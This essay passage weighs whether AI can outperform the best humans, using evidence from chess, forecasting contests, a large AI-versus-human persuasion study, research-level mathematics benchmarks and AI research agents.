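Draws make the top of the chess rating scale hard to interpret. Most experts believe that a chess game without mistakes ends in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a program that never makes a losing mistake can draw with a perfect opponent that understands the game far better. When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a gap of only 100 rating points. A perfect player that won two games in 100 and drew the rest would be seven rating points ahead. Organisers of computer tournaments often start games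 from unequal positions to get fewer draws.

People have also improved by studying machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Play improved after AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess that were missing from human games, then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four did better afterwards on other positions with the same ideas.

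People had studied Go intensively for centuries before 2016. They have since improved by learning from Go programs, which suggests that a lack of good ideas, as well as the capacity of their brains, had limited their play. They are still much weaker than the programs.

### Errors that nobody can avoid

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess because people are slow, and that few real-world tasks benefit as much from speed. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, they think people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the reasoning is.

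"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. It acknowledges that these predictions are hard to make precise, because people have minor weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience.

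A simple calculation shows what irreducible error means. Suppose that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent, given everything anyone could know today. One way to score a forecast is to take the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and square it. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

(forecast − p)² + p × (1 − p).

| Forecast | Avoidable part | Unavoidable part | Average penalty |
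|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60 percent | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 90 percent | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Someone who says 60 percent can reduce the penalty only from 0.22 to 0.21, even with perfect reasoning.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days. Halving the initial measurement error would then make forecasts useful for only two more days, and 20 more days would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, which better reasoning can't replace.

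But this limit on accuracy is far above what an unaided person can achieve. Nobody can tell by looking at the sky whether it will rain in five days, but computer forecasts are useful that far ahead. Irreducible error also depends on the available information. A forecaster who sees a 70 percent chance of rain may raise it to 95 percent after looking at a satellite picture. Irreducible error therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only if trained people already use nearly all the information available to them.

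Ordinary forecasters clearly don't predict events as accurately as possible. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues compared them with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is less clear how much more accurate than superforecasters anyone could be.

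### AI in forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters, who answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 scored questions.

The contests use questions about the future because tests on past events are unreliable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results up to May, warns that a bot tested on past events may find the answer by accident, for example in an article that a search engine has misdated. According to the review, this problem makes most earlier claims that AI had equalled the best forecasters doubtful.

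In each contest, a team of top bots competes against a team of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores so far. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
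| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores use logarithms of probabilities, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the true answer 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. The summer score of −0.26 corresponds to about 0.3 percent less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that season, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

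Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The developer of the winning bot spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

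*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark it runs. A projection from the institute's earlier results had put this in November. De Neufville has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. AI also beat people at predicting which new ventures would succeed, according to *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026).

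Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment provides forecasts by people, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. It says many of the benchmark's questions concern things like climate records, while its clients ask about new political situations and other problems with little data. It also suspects that the AI systems may be copying betting-market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices researchers had shown it.

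AI also seems weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse at these than the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts matter more to someone choosing a policy than a forecast of who will win.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Calling the forecasting prediction already false would go too far, because they predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained teams, and it has only caught up with them.

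If people are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off close to the professionals'. The bot team gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. The slowdown may be a sign of levelling off or just chance.

Professionals now use AI themselves, so the comparison is also no longer between machines and unaided people. In an experiment with 991 participants, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. Without AI, the professionals would therefore probably score lower.

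Even if AI never becomes more accurate than the best people, it can improve results by being cheap. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government department could get thousands of AI forecasts for the price of one human forecast.

### Persuading people

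Persuasion is the easiest way to test Vinding's guess that people are already nearly as good as possible at dealing with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

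The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Points gained, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
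|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI gained about 13 points overall. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI's result in the same experiment, which was slightly higher than its overall gain. In the main analysis of the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

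In eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but it isn't clear that they became more persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

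This result partly supports Vinding. At human length and speed, the AI argued no better than the best people, which is what we would expect if those people were already close to the ceiling. But the unrestricted AI got clearly better results by making about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant in most areas, but persuasion by text appears to be an exception.

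A system can become more persuasive without reasoning better or becoming more accurate if false claims persuade people as well as true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people give up nothing by changing a rating. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. This result therefore doesn't contradict their prediction as they worded it, but the broader idea that trained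 people are close to the limit of persuasion looks doubtful, at least for text.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

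### Mathematics

Mathematics involves little chance and needs no laboratory, so better reasoning should improve its results more directly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch later corrected errors across FrontierMath and published a new version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on that version in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the leading models.

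The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain such a large rise. A system with a full score on the test could still get better at mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor compare solving a benchmark to climbing what looks like the highest peak and finding a higher one behind it.

Unsolved problems are a better test because nobody can have trained a model on the answers. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* mentions news of "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI". Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, later judged the prediction clearly wrong, and then found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous.

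In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

These results show no sign of a ceiling near human ability, and of the tasks considered here, mathematics probably provides the best evidence for premise 4. However, proving many obscure theorems does not amount to surpassing the best mathematicians, who also decide which questions are worth asking.

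### Work that has to wait

In most other fields, thinking is only part of the work. Vinding asks how much sooner AlphaZero's hardware would have been ready if a team of sped-up brain emulations had worked on it. Someone would still have had to mine the raw materials, transport them and assemble the machines. He doubts the process would have been anywhere near twice as fast.

If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

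1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The table shows the result when thinking becomes 1,000 times faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 9.9 times |
| 99 percent | 91 times |

Vinding's estimate is therefore reasonable for any project in which thinking takes less than half the time.

The formula leaves out the possibility that better thinking reduces the other work. Suppose a project spends one year on thinking and nine years on 30 experiments, done one after another. Thinking 1,000 times faster would save about a year. Choosing and interpreting the experiments well enough to need only ten would save six years. Learning more from each experiment is more valuable when experiments are slow, so premise 3 can matter even where speed doesn't.

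Some delays are harder to avoid, as in a drug trial that has to follow patients for years.

AI research needs little besides computers, so AI systems working on it should face fewer of these delays. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

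Slow deliveries of materials can't explain these failures. The agents probably lacked some of the judgement that experienced researchers have, and better reasoning might supply it. The study is therefore evidence of a weakness in current agents rather than a limit set by the task, but two cases are too few to show how common that weakness is.

Other people's time and attention also limit results. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a campaign may gain more from a larger audience than from a better argument. Their participants were paid, and few voters would chat with a campaign's AI for 14 minutes without being paid.

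Checking results also takes people's time. If a specialist needed a week to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 14 years to check them all. The software Lean can do much of the checking for mathematical proofs, but no comparable program can confirm that a new drug is safe or that a bridge design will last.
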